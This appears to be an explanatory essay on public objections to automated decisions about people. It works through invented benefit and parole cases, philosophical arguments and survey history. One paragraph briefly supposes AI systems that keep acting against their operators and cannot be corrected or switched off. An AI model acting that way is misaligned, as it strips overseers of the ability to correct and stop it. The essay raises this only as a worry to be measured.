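# Public Concern About Handing Decisions to Machines, and the Demand for Human Control

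## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a target that a computer makes by applying a rule or a statistical model. Public bodies use such decisions to sort benefit claims and job applications. Many people object, some because they think a machine's decision about a human life can be inhumane. The objection goes back at least to the years when most people first had to deal with computers or their paperwork. In late 1964, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wore a sign that read "Please don't bend, fold, spindle or mutilate me." The Free Speech Movement's *Newsletter* (1964), published by students revolting against the university's administration, called the sign perhaps the best expression of the source of their strength. It added that they were human beings and that nobody could treat them as raw material forever.

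The sign was a joke about punch cards, stiff paper cards with holes that stored data for machines to read. Berkeley used them for class registration. The Smithsonian curator Lubar, in *Do Not Fold, Spindle or Mutilate*, dates the first warnings on the cards to the 1930s, about when the public began to receive them (Social Security cheques were punch cards). By the 1960s telephone companies and department stores were sending them out as bills. A crease could jam the machine, and a spindle was an upright spike on which clerks stuck finished paperwork. The cards therefore carried a printed warning to handle them carefully, and the student was asking for the same treatment. Others punched blank cards so that the holes spelled "FSM" and "STRIKE" and wore them as name tags, and some students burned their registration cards. Lubar's interpretation is that the cards had come to stand for dehumanisation,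 or treating a person as less than a person, for example as a number. Even before the revolt, a student editorial of April 1964 described an imagined undergraduate who feels he is one of 27,500 IBM cards in the registrar's office.

The quarrel began when administrators banned students from recruiting and raising money for political causes on campus, then threatened four of the leaders with discipline. No machine had made the decisions the students were fighting, so it would be a mistake to treat the episode as a measure of opinion about computers. The people who resented impersonal processing also wanted more protection from personal discretion. A page earlier in the same issue of the newsletter, they looked forward to detailed rules of procedure, precise enough to stop anyone from singling out students arbitrarily. Both wishes are reasonable, but they conflict whenever an office has to choose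 between applying a rule and letting an official decide.

### From a record to an outcome

In this invented example, Ruth Hale has lost her job and claimed a means-tested benefit. The first payment is weeks away, so she asks for an advance of £570. That is about the average in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion in all, according to its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The benefit office's computer record of Ruth has four relevant entries: savings of £4,200, a bank account 19 days old, two changes of address in the past year, and nothing from an employer for last month.

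Some of the work is just following rules. The limit on savings and capital for Universal Credit is £16,000, according to the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity (CPAG, 2023). Ruth has well under that, so she passes. A clerk with the same rule and the same record would give the same answer, so a claimant seems to lose nothing by leaving the comparison to a computer, except the chance that the clerk would bend the rule. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly says that a system that only checks an age limit set by regulation doesn't replace anyone's judgement, and that the Canadian rules on automated decisions don't apply to it.

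For the advance, however, the office has to guess whether a request is fraudulent. Suppose it uses a statistical model that its analysts fitted to past requests that investigators had marked as fraudulent or honest. Every request starts with 4 points. A bank account less than a month old adds 12, two changes of address within a year add 9, and a missing entry from an employer adds 5. Ruth's score is 4 + 12 + 9 + 5 = 30, which means that 30 of every 100 past requests with that score turned out to be fraudulent. Her score is above the office's threshold of 25, so her request is refused.

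Real models combine more entries in ways that are harder to read, but the steps come in a similar order. The DWP calls its advances model a "supervised machine learning classifier", meaning a program that learns from labelled past cases how to sort new ones. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

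Now suppose that Ruth is honest. She left a violent partner, slept at a friend's flat, then found a room and opened an account that he could not get at. The record shows the new account and both moves but has no box for the reason. Her score of 30 is still correct, because 700 of every 1,000 people with that score are honest. Refusing all 1,000 an advance of £570 stops £171,000 of fraud and keeps £399,000 from people who should have had it. Whether that is justified depends on how much a week without money harms an honest claimant, and a model fitted to fraud cases has no information about that. The office would have paid Ruth if the threshold had been 35, but its managers chose 25. They also chose which entries to collect and which old cases to count as fraud. The refusal therefore involved plenty of human judgement, but the managers were judging claimants as a group and had never heard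 of Ruth.

### The same claim under four arrangements

How much all this matters to Ruth depends on where in the process a person comes in.

The machine may serve only as an adviser, an arrangement called decision support. A caseworker opens Ruth's file, sees the score of 30 beside it, and makes up his own mind. He might ring her, hear about the partner, and pay the claim. Nothing happens until he decides. He has to look at every claim, including the ones that score 4, so this is an expensive way to use a model.

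A second possibility is that the computer drafts the refusal and an officer must confirm or reject it before it takes effect. He formally has the same power as the caseworker, but he starts from the computer's answer, and agreeing with it takes the least effort. If he gets through 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, he has under two and a half minutes for each, so he won't have time to phone many people.

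When Britain's advances model marks a request as high-risk, the request always goes to an employee who decides whether to approve it, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The claimant may therefore wait longer for the money. The employee doesn't choose which requests he reviews, so a model that flags some groups more often than others can make those groups wait more often, however careful he is. Computer Weekly reported that the Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis had found bias. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, has since said it is assured that the safeguards against unnecessary bias are effective, though it was looking at the risk to those citizens in particular.

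Under human review on appeal, the refusal takes effect at once, and Ruth gets a letter explaining how to challenge it. A person will look at her case if she asks, but she has to open the letter, decide that the refusal is worth challenging, and manage without the £570 in the meantime. If one in five of the 700 honest claimants appeals and every appeal succeeds, 140 people get their money late and 560 never get it. An office that looked only at its appeals would see just the 140 mistakes it had corrected.

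Finally, there may be no human involved before or after the decision. Ruth can apply again, but her score will stay the same unless her record changes.

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect without any real human judgement, and many legal protections apply only to that category. The category includes some decisions in which people have a role. The refusal that stopped Ruth's money was solely automated when it took effect, even though it was open to appeal. A decision is arguably also solely automated if an officer confirms the system's draft without reading it. Official usage of "automated" is broader still. The Canadian guide calls a decision partially automated whenever a system contributes to it, even by giving the officer a summary.

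Canada has also tied the choice of arrangement to the stakes. An earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025, allowed low-impact decisions without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases. A headline about "decisions by AI" could refer to any of these arrangements, and Ruth's chances of getting her £570 differ a good deal among them.

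### Three worries that share a vocabulary

People have objected to machines making decisions for different reasons since at least the 1960s. Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, writes that the Berkeley marchers and many other Americans saw computers as technologies of dehumanisation, of centralised bureaucracy and ultimately of the Vietnam War. Turner and Jandric recall an anti-draft chant that also used the punch-card warning, turning a slogan about class registration into one about conscription. Lubar finds a different fear in Germany and the Netherlands, where the backlash against record-keeping in the 1960s and 1970s was about the power of the state behind the cards.

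One worry, Ruth's, is about being judged by a machine. A person subject to a decision may complain that the answer was wrong, that nobody listened, or that she cannot find out the reason. A correct answer removes only the first complaint. Researchers can find out whether people have this worry by comparing how they react to the same refusal from an official and from a computer. To find out whether the worry is well founded, they need to know how many honest claimants each way of deciding turns down, and whether those claimants had a chance to explain themselves. People's reactions may not match this evidence, since they might resent an accurate system or be content with a bad one that they have never noticed.

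Another worry is that machines will take over collective or military decisions, such as how to divide a budget or which building to bomb. This includes autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action. There may be no claimant, and an appeal is useless after a strike, so the dispute is about who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result. Canada's guide happens to separate this worry from the first. The directive does not cover policy decisions or the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does cover the Department of National Defence. A survey is useful evidence here only if its questions specify the decision and the machine's role, since "using AI to plan a budget" could mean anything from using a spreadsheet to replacing parliament. Apart from opinion, the useful evidence is in orders and procedures, which can show whether a person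 chose the target and had the time and information to choose otherwise.

People also fear losing control of AI systems altogether. Ruth's benefit office can take back the job it gave its model. If it lost control, the system would keep acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they could not correct it or switch it off. This could happen even with a system that nobody had handed a decision. Surveys can measure how many people fear this, but respondents are making a forecast, and even a large majority can be wrong. Better evidence of the risk would come from tests and incident reports that record whether systems stop when told to and stay within their permissions, and whether their operators can tell.

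The demand for human control, meaning broadly that people should be able to direct, stop and answer for what a machine does, can grow out of any of these worries, which is partly why speakers shift from one to another. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), for example, responds to rules about administrative decisions by calling for mandatory safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. These measures may be sensible for advanced systems, but they would do little for Ruth, who was refused by a model that added up four numbers exactly as designed. A survey that asks whether people are "worried about computers making decisions" also mixes different worries, because it counts a yes from someone thinking of a benefit office and a yes from someone thinking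 of a runaway machine in the same percentage.

### Samples and vignettes

Much of the evidence about these worries comes from surveys and experiments, which differ in what they can show. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population. Nearly all American adults, for example, have a chance of being selected for the Pew Research Center's panel. For a quota sample, a polling firm takes volunteers until it has the right numbers of, say, women, pensioners and northerners. The sample matches the population on those traits but may differ on others. A vignette experiment tests whether one feature of a case affects how people judge it. Researchers invent a short case, vary that feature, and assign readers to the versions at random. Five hundred people might read that a caseworker refused Ruth's advance, and another five hundred that a computer did, with every other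 word the same. If the first group rates the refusal at 4.1 out of 7 for fairness and the second at 3.3, and the gap is too large to be chance, then the difference in who decided caused it. Because readers are assigned at random, a sample of volunteers is often enough to show that an effect exists, though its size may differ in the wider population. These experiments also measure reactions to reading about a refusal, which is a much milder experience than losing £570.

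The choice of sample can change a finding completely. Good Authority recounts how an Economist/YouGov poll of online volunteers appeared to show widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans, until Pew asked a probability sample and found very little. Pew blamed "bogus" respondents who answer insincerely, and Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* points to the incentive volunteers have, since they collect a small reward for each survey and can take as many as they like. Online volunteers are also probably more at ease with machines than other people are, which could skew polls about computers. Even a random sample, as Undark (2024) observes, includes only people who were willing to answer the pollster's message.

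## The argument that machine decisions can be inhumane

Someone who calls a machine's decision inhumane may mean that the machine cannot show mercy, that it misses the exceptional case, that it offends the dignity of the person affected, or that nobody is accountable for the result. Some writers hold that a judge should be someone who could one day be put on trial, and others that citizens lose their part in government when they cannot understand how it makes decisions. Whether people are right to object depends on which of these complaints they are making, because the complaints have different premises and a reply that answers one can fail to answer another.

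An invented case about parole, which is early release from prison under supervision, shows the differences. Daniel Price is 31 and has served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence for armed robbery. The parole authority uses a model fitted to the records of past prisoners. Daniel's score is 34, meaning that 34 of every 100 released prisoners with that score committed another crime within three years. The authority refuses anyone above 30. It refuses Daniel without anyone reading his file, and he can't apply again for two years.

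Two facts are missing from the file. The first is why Daniel refused orders to return to his cell block last spring, which counted as two breaches of discipline and added 12 points to his score. Men there had threatened him after he gave evidence about an attack on a guard. Without those points he would have scored 22 and gone home. The second is that his mother has cancer and probably won't live two years. Only the threats bear on how dangerous he is, but a parole board might still release him because of his mother's illness.

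### Mercy

The classic version of the complaint about mercy comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of the same name, Weizenbaum granted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can eventually program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion that don't fit into a calculation.

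However intelligent machines became, he thought, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans." *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he pointed out that engineers could build a system to interview psychiatric outpatients and write up their profiles, complete with charts, but asked whether anyone ought to give a machine that job.

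Applied to Daniel, the argument is roughly that a humane parole decision requires some understanding of what two more years in prison would do to him and his mother. The model has no such understanding, so it can't be moved by their situation. An engineer might answer that the authority could add a box for a dying parent and take ten points off the score of any prisoner who ticks it. Daniel would then score 24 and go home. But every prisoner who ticked the box would be entitled to the same reduction, and giving a prisoner what the rules owe him isn't mercy. Releasing one prisoner in fifty at random wouldn't be mercy either. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) conclude that mercy can't be automated even in principle, and that a humane legal system needs it.

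*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the fullest reply to most of these complaints. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether anything justifies a legal right to have a person decide. He argues that nobody is entitled to an official's mercy, so the hope of receiving it cannot be the basis of a right. He adds that mercy is already scarce in criminal justice, and he sees no reason why a revival of it should begin with algorithms.

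That seems correct about Daniel's claim to be free but less convincing about his claim to a hearing. No prisoner has a right to a pardon, but a government that closed the office that reads pardon petitions would take away every prisoner's chance of a hearing.

A more awkward reply is that officials aren't supposed to be merciful either. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as impersonal by design. He argued that the more fully it developed, the more completely it kept love, hatred and every other personal feeling out of official business, and that people counted this as its special virtue. A clerk who adds up Daniel's points from a printed table and tells him she can't make exceptions is doing what Weber described, so if the computer's refusal is inhumane, hers is too.

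Weizenbaum would probably have agreed, since he wrote, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, that computers had merely reinforced older pressures towards a rationalistic view of society and a mechanistic image of man. Weber's account therefore extends the complaint to many offices staffed by people rather than refuting it.

The clerk still differs from the computer because she can break the rule. She might read Daniel's letter and take it to someone with discretion. She might also do favours for her friends and delay the files of people she dislikes. The rules exist to prevent this, which is also why the Berkeley students, who hated being treated like punch cards, wanted more of them. A computer rules out both her kindness and her spite. How much that matters depends on whether prisoners meet kindness or spite more often.

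### The exceptional case

Daniel's breaches of discipline raise a complaint about knowledge rather than feeling. Like Ruth, Daniel is penalized for what other people with the same recorded traits did, because the record doesn't show how he differs from them. Huq retells a real example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error, and nobody discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

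People generalise too. A board member who has met forty prisoners with breaches of discipline will have a view about the forty-first. Huq points out that a human may rely on statistics, and that designers can supply a machine with evidence about the individual. The argument assumes that a machine would use only group statistics while a parole board would consider Daniel as an individual, which some boards would fail to do.

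The larger reply is that people make more mistakes than machines. The usual evidence is a study of bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that following the model instead of the judges could cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to turn up in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

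These figures come from simulations on old data, and no court used them to release anyone. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Huq cites a similar result for people arrested for domestic violence, where a model might have halved repeat offending among those released, from 20% to 10%. He also notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual. Even with those reservations, the bail study makes it hard to treat a human judge as the safe choice. Some of the people in jail were presumably there because a judge had misread them and missed what was exceptional about their cases.

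Letting a person correct the machine can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 parole cases. Reviewers check all 1,000 and correct 50 of the mistakes, including Daniel's, but they also overturn 80 correct results. The total rises to 230 mistakes, so Daniel is better off, but prisoners and the public are on the whole worse off. Huq thinks this happens in practice, and cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and made the predictions less accurate.

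His other example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges in the United States had to follow until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. One study he cites found that a defendant could get six more months just by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies found wider racial disparities as well. The guidelines don't predict anything, so this example is better evidence about what happens when officials regain discretion than about risk models. Huq considers whether some of the new variation came from judges noticing real differences between offenders, but he doubts it.

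He concludes that because every system makes some mistakes, we should ask whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed. This is a sensible way to design a parole authority, but a strange thing to say to Daniel, who can agree that the model is the best available and still want someone to hear about the threats.

Huq takes one version of Daniel's complaint more seriously, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner is out, and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Unlike her belief, the owner's didn't depend on what the screen was showing.

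The distinction matters when an authority has to establish what someone did. Suppose 90 of every 100 prisoners with Daniel's traits belong to a gang, and on that basis the authority punishes him for belonging to one. He would be punished whether or not he had joined, so the punishment would give him no reason to stay out. But Huq thinks predictions are different. Governments make everyone wear seat belts based on statistics about drivers in general, and he sees no reason to hold bail or parole decisions to a higher standard.

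The comparison with seat belts isn't very good. Wearing a seat belt hardly burdens a careful driver, and every other driver has to wear one too. If Daniel is refused parole, he spends two more years in prison, which his neighbour with a score of 29 doesn't have to serve.

There is a deeper disagreement about what parole decisions are. Huq says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future, which puts him closer to Weizenbaum than the title of his article suggests. He can accept machine decisions about parole because he treats them as predictions. But if a parole board also has to consider whether nine years is enough punishment, or whether a son should see his mother before she dies, then by his own standard, people should still make at least part of the decision. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) raise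 this objection against all arguments for machines that rest on human failings. They argue that decisions about people involve distinctive emotional and moral considerations, so the awfulness of human judges doesn't show that a machine would be better.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity is clearest when the decision is to kill. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compared lawful killing to a verdict. He argued that both require someone to weigh the reasons for and against, and that a killing without human judgement is arbitrary even if the weapon hits a legitimate target. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should have no power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality.

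Heyns also gave the best reply to this argument, which is that robots would not kill out of panic, revenge or spite, as soldiers sometimes do. A villager might well prefer to face an accurate machine than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Those who argue from dignity have to hold that, even if the machine were less likely to kill her, there would be something wrong with her death if it did, because the machine would not understand that it was ending a life.

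Putting a person in charge would not necessarily solve the problem. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the authorities to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. According to Huq, the court objected that the state would be treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. A government minister would have given the order, so people can also violate dignity by weighing lives against one another.

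Daniel is facing two years in prison rather than death, and in cases like his Huq thinks that dignity may favour the machine. At an hour-long hearing, powerful strangers could read out the worst thing he has ever done and perhaps take a dislike to him. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare, who often feel stigma, might also feel less judged by a machine. But Woebot had no power over its users, who could close the app, and Daniel might take less comfort in not feeling judged by a machine that was keeping him in prison.

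Huq also complains that the word "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. He cites a 2011 survey of US Supreme Court opinions that found the justices using it in five senses, from the status of an institution to the integrity of a person. Anyone who argues for human judges on this ground has to specify which sense they mean, then show that people respect dignity in that sense better than machines do.

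The Catholic Church is more definite about what machines lack. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching, to safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and the condition of workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* traces the encyclical's doctrine to *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. The departments insisted that intelligence in its fullest sense includes conscience, responsibility and a soul, so no algorithm can replace human discernment.

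A believer who accepts this need not worry that newer models will prove it wrong. Someone who doesn't believe in souls will want another reason to think that a parole board has the quality that matters. Even if machines cannot discern, a believer still has to show that every decision about a person calls for discernment. Few people would say that applying the savings limit to Ruth's benefit claim does.

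### Someone to answer for it

Suppose Daniel finds out about the 12 points and wants to know who did this to him. The guard who reported the breaches wrote down what he saw. The statisticians fitted the model to the records they had. The managers picked 30 as the threshold without knowing that Daniel existed, and then a computer sent the letter. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn make it even harder to hold anyone responsible, because their makers and operators cannot predict everything they will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control.

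The gap is small in Daniel's case because a table of points with a fixed threshold works as anyone who read it would expect, and the managers can answer for setting the threshold at 30. Huq similarly argues that decisions made by machine learning in general do have reasons, but that people supplied them long before anyone applied, as in Ruth's benefit office. Human institutions are also good at spreading blame. For example, when a board of five votes in private, each member can blame the other four for the decision.

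Lawmakers could also give Daniel an individual right to contest AI decisions, as Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*. The right would be modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, and would let him require the authority to defend the 12 points. A machine could still make the initial decision, so the complaint that nobody answers mainly supports assigning responsibility and only indirectly supports having human judges.

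The managers can defend their policy, but no one ever decided that Daniel in particular should stay in prison. Many people would feel that he deserves at least that much attention, though it's hard to know how much it would be worth to him if the official had only four minutes for his file.

### A judge who could be a defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, write that human experts can still catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but that this defence of human judgement will weaken as technology improves. They offer another defence, based on democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. This "role-reversibility" gives judgement an element of "there but for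 the grace of god" and makes a verdict part of a community's rule over itself.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour this year could be the defendant next year. They consider this one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their position goes against that of many legal scholars, who, according to a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, have come to treat automation and standardisation as an ideal.

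Parole boards fit the theory less well than juries do. One of the people deciding about Daniel might be a retired police chief who is very unlikely ever to ask for parole, but she or her son still could. The model can't go to prison, miss a funeral or be afraid of the men on its cell block. Heyns makes much the same point about weapons when he remarks that machines lack mortality. A soldier can be killed himself, so he knows what he is taking from the person he shoots.

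Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that a state with AI judges might reach those ends in some other way. Human judges would still have to be able to change places with the defendant, but AI judges wouldn't necessarily have to. Restraint is plausibly one such end. People who may suffer under a rule have a reason not to make it cruel. Legislators who approved a parole model would have the same reason, provided the model applied to them and their families as it does to Daniel.

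This is a strong reply if changing places is only a means to something else. But Henderson and Brennan-Marquez seem to think it matters in itself. In their later article they describe role-reversibility as a deontic reason for human judgement, a duty that holds whatever the results. On their view Daniel is entitled to have an equal judge him, just as citizens are entitled to a vote whether or not voting produces the best government. People who find that comparison convincing won't care much that a computer could supply the same restraint.

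### Government that citizens cannot follow

The objection from democracy can also apply to a whole system of government. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) used "algocracy" to mean government through computer algorithms. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in them and understand them, and that relying on opaque systems gives citizens fewer opportunities to do either. He considered both resisting and accommodating such systems, and expected neither to succeed without risking other things that people value about public decisions.

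The political question in Daniel's case is why two refusals to obey an order should count 12 points against him. The answer depends partly on how much obedience a prison should be able to demand, and citizens can reasonably disagree about that. A newspaper could print a short table of points and a legislature could debate it, but if a model combines thousands of entries, there may be nothing to print that a reader could use.

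Huq answers that the existing system is hardly transparent. A defendant without legal training is likely to find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and Huq sees no movement to simplify criminal procedure for its own sake. A printed table is easier to inspect than a parole board's reasoning, so the objection applies to opaque decisions, whether a model or a board makes them.

He has more sympathy with a related worry about power. Machine learning needs a lot of data and computing, so it most benefits the state and large firms, which were already more powerful than the people they deal with. But he doubts that an individual right to a human decision would help, because scattered people under pressure from the state would have to use it one at a time. Decades of experience with criminal defendants' rights also suggest that officials find ways around such rights. He would rather break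 up the concentrations of power directly.

Huq concedes that human discretion has an advantage. The designers of such a tool have to specify its goal completely, whereas a legislature can leave a standard such as "fit for release" open and let officials work out its meaning over many cases. If the public changes its mind about prison discipline, parole decisions can then change without anyone rewriting a model. Huq thinks other institutions could do this equally well. But they would have to do it deliberately, and a parole authority that is content with its model has little incentive to start.

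### What better machines would change

Suppose the authority replaces its table of points with a far more capable system. The new system interviews Daniel about what happened last spring, checks his story against the guard's and takes off the 12 points. It gives him a clear and truthful explanation, and over 10,000 cases it makes fewer mistakes than any board.

Little is left of the complaint about the exceptional case, which was always about what the decision-maker knew. Some prisoners will have circumstances that nobody thought to ask about, but boards miss such circumstances too. Here Daniel needs something like Huq's alternative, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means one that rests on sound data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance.

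The explanation would answer only half of Danaher's objection. It would let citizens understand the system, but people can understand a government and still have no say in it.

Whether the complaint about mercy still holds depends on what Weizenbaum meant by compassion. A capable system might respond to suffering in all the right ways, and recommend Daniel's release for his mother's sake when a tired board would not have. If compassion is only that, Weizenbaum was wrong that computers would always lack it. But good behaviour doesn't prove compassion if compassion requires feeling something, and greater capability might never supply that feeling. The argument from dignity involves a similar doubt, since a system could give an excellent account of the value of a life without anyone knowing whether it had grasped that value.

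Better machines could make the problem of responsibility worse, because the people who wrote a table of points knew what it would do, while the people who build a system that conducts its own interviews know much less about what it will do. A legislature can respond without any technical advance, by passing a statute that makes the head of the parole authority liable for every refusal. Capability affects the complaint about role-reversibility least, since even a system that was right about every prisoner could never be a prisoner itself.

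People may also stop minding machine decisions. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising to people today may seem sensible to their children. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, expects that public preferences for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. That would weaken any complaint based on how it feels to be refused by a machine. But it wouldn't show that people were right to accept machine decisions, since people have got used to some very cruel institutions.

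A valid complaint doesn't always call for a human decision-maker, either. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the usual reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to foster human agency in ways that go beyond putting a person in the process. For Daniel, that might mean the power to see his record and correct it before a person or a machine scores him.

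Someone who still insists on a human judge has to give up the benefits of better machine decisions, and those benefits grow as machines improve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez openly accept this, and hold that their reason would stand even if machines became demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense. On the most favourable estimate in the bail study, 42 of every 100 jailed defendants could have waited for trial at home with no increase in crime. If a real system could achieve that, insisting on a human judge would keep those 42 in jail so that an equal could judge them, and they might understandably ask for the machine.

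## What population surveys have found since the 1960s

Pollsters have asked the public about computers since at least 1963, but they have rarely asked anyone to choose between an accurate machine and a fallible judge. The early questions were often about whether computers treat people as numbers. More recent ones have been about which decisions people would let AI make. Americans in 2026 disagree about whether AI should have any part in decisions such as hiring and parole, but very few would let it decide alone.

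### The record from 1963 to 1983

In 1970, Robert S. Lee published the results of a 1963 American survey. He found that people saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines", according to *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study that Morrison published in 1983. Worries about machines making decisions fit the second view better, because someone who sees a computer as a tool expects it to do what its user wants.

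In a 1971 survey sponsored by the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and Time magazine, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed, according to Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). But *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) describes a large national survey, probably the same one, in which a majority of Americans thought computers were making life better.

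The Canadian record is much fuller. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), by the Social Survey Research Centre for the federal Department of Communications, reports a June 1971 survey of 1,030 people in a cross-section of communities, who agreed or disagreed with a long series of statements. Of these respondents, 62% agreed that computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers, and 29% disagreed. About seven in ten agreed that computers can cause serious errors because they don't take human factors into account, which is close to Daniel's complaint about his 12 points. Another statement, that people were going too far in using computers, drew agreement from 43%, and 28% thought computers would take over our personal lives.

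But 86% also agreed that computers are important in scientific research. If 86% agreed with one statement and 62% with another, at least 48% must have agreed with both. The Canadian researchers concluded that nearly everyone had two conflicting sets of attitudes. People saw the benefits to society but feared what the same progress would do to them and their families.

Of the two statements about decisions, 53% agreed that computers will enable government and business to make better decisions, and 31% disagreed. Only 35% agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, and 50% disagreed. In the first statement, officials and managers still decide with a computer's help, while in the second the computer decides. Canadians in 1971 seem to have already preferred decision support to automated decisions, though nobody had asked them to compare the two. The statements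 also differ in other ways, since agreeing with the second means admitting that a machine can do something important better than people.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The largest group, which they called depersonalisation and loss of control, included the statements about becoming numbers, going too far and ignoring human factors. The statement about computers making important decisions better than people belonged to a different group, together with one about accuracy. This is an early sign that the public, like legal scholars, may have seen accuracy and dignity as separate matters, so that people could think highly of a computer's decisions and still feel that it turned them into numbers. The evidence is weak, because seven groups together accounted for only 53% of the variation in the answers.

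Answers to the question about dehumanisation were very different four years after the American survey. In the Creative Computing survey, which 843 people answered between February and July 1975, only 37% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed. Ahl (1976), who wrote up the survey, described this as "a rather positive shift in attitude".

The 17-point fall between the 1971 survey and Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) is too large to be chance, but the two surveys aren't comparable. Creative Computing was a computer magazine. Its respondents came from both the United States and Germany but were not a national sample of either country, and about a third had training or experience in computing. The wording may also have changed a little. The 1976 statement was "Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number", and Ahl says only that the questions he compared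 with the 1971 survey were similarly worded.

The published account is also inconsistent. Ahl writes that 36% of the respondents were young people or students, but the magazine's table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, which would make the adults 36%. He seems to have swapped the two groups. If the table is right, the 37% figure comes from a non-random sample of 300 people.

The Australians in Morrison's survey were more worried than Lee's North American respondents. They expressed a lot of concern that computers would put people out of work and dehumanise them, and they were uneasy about how much control computers could have over their lives. The study suggests that attitudes may have changed since Lee's survey, but comparing Australia with North America can't show that, because Australians may have been just as worried in 1963.

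### Hiring, loans, admission and parole

Recent survey questions are more specific. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about the use of AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

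Most of the others accepted AI as an assistant, 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The three answers for parole add up to less than 90%, so more than one person in ten must have been unsure or given no answer. Hardly anyone supports what Daniel's parole authority did with his score, but about a quarter of Americans would let a parole board see such a score.

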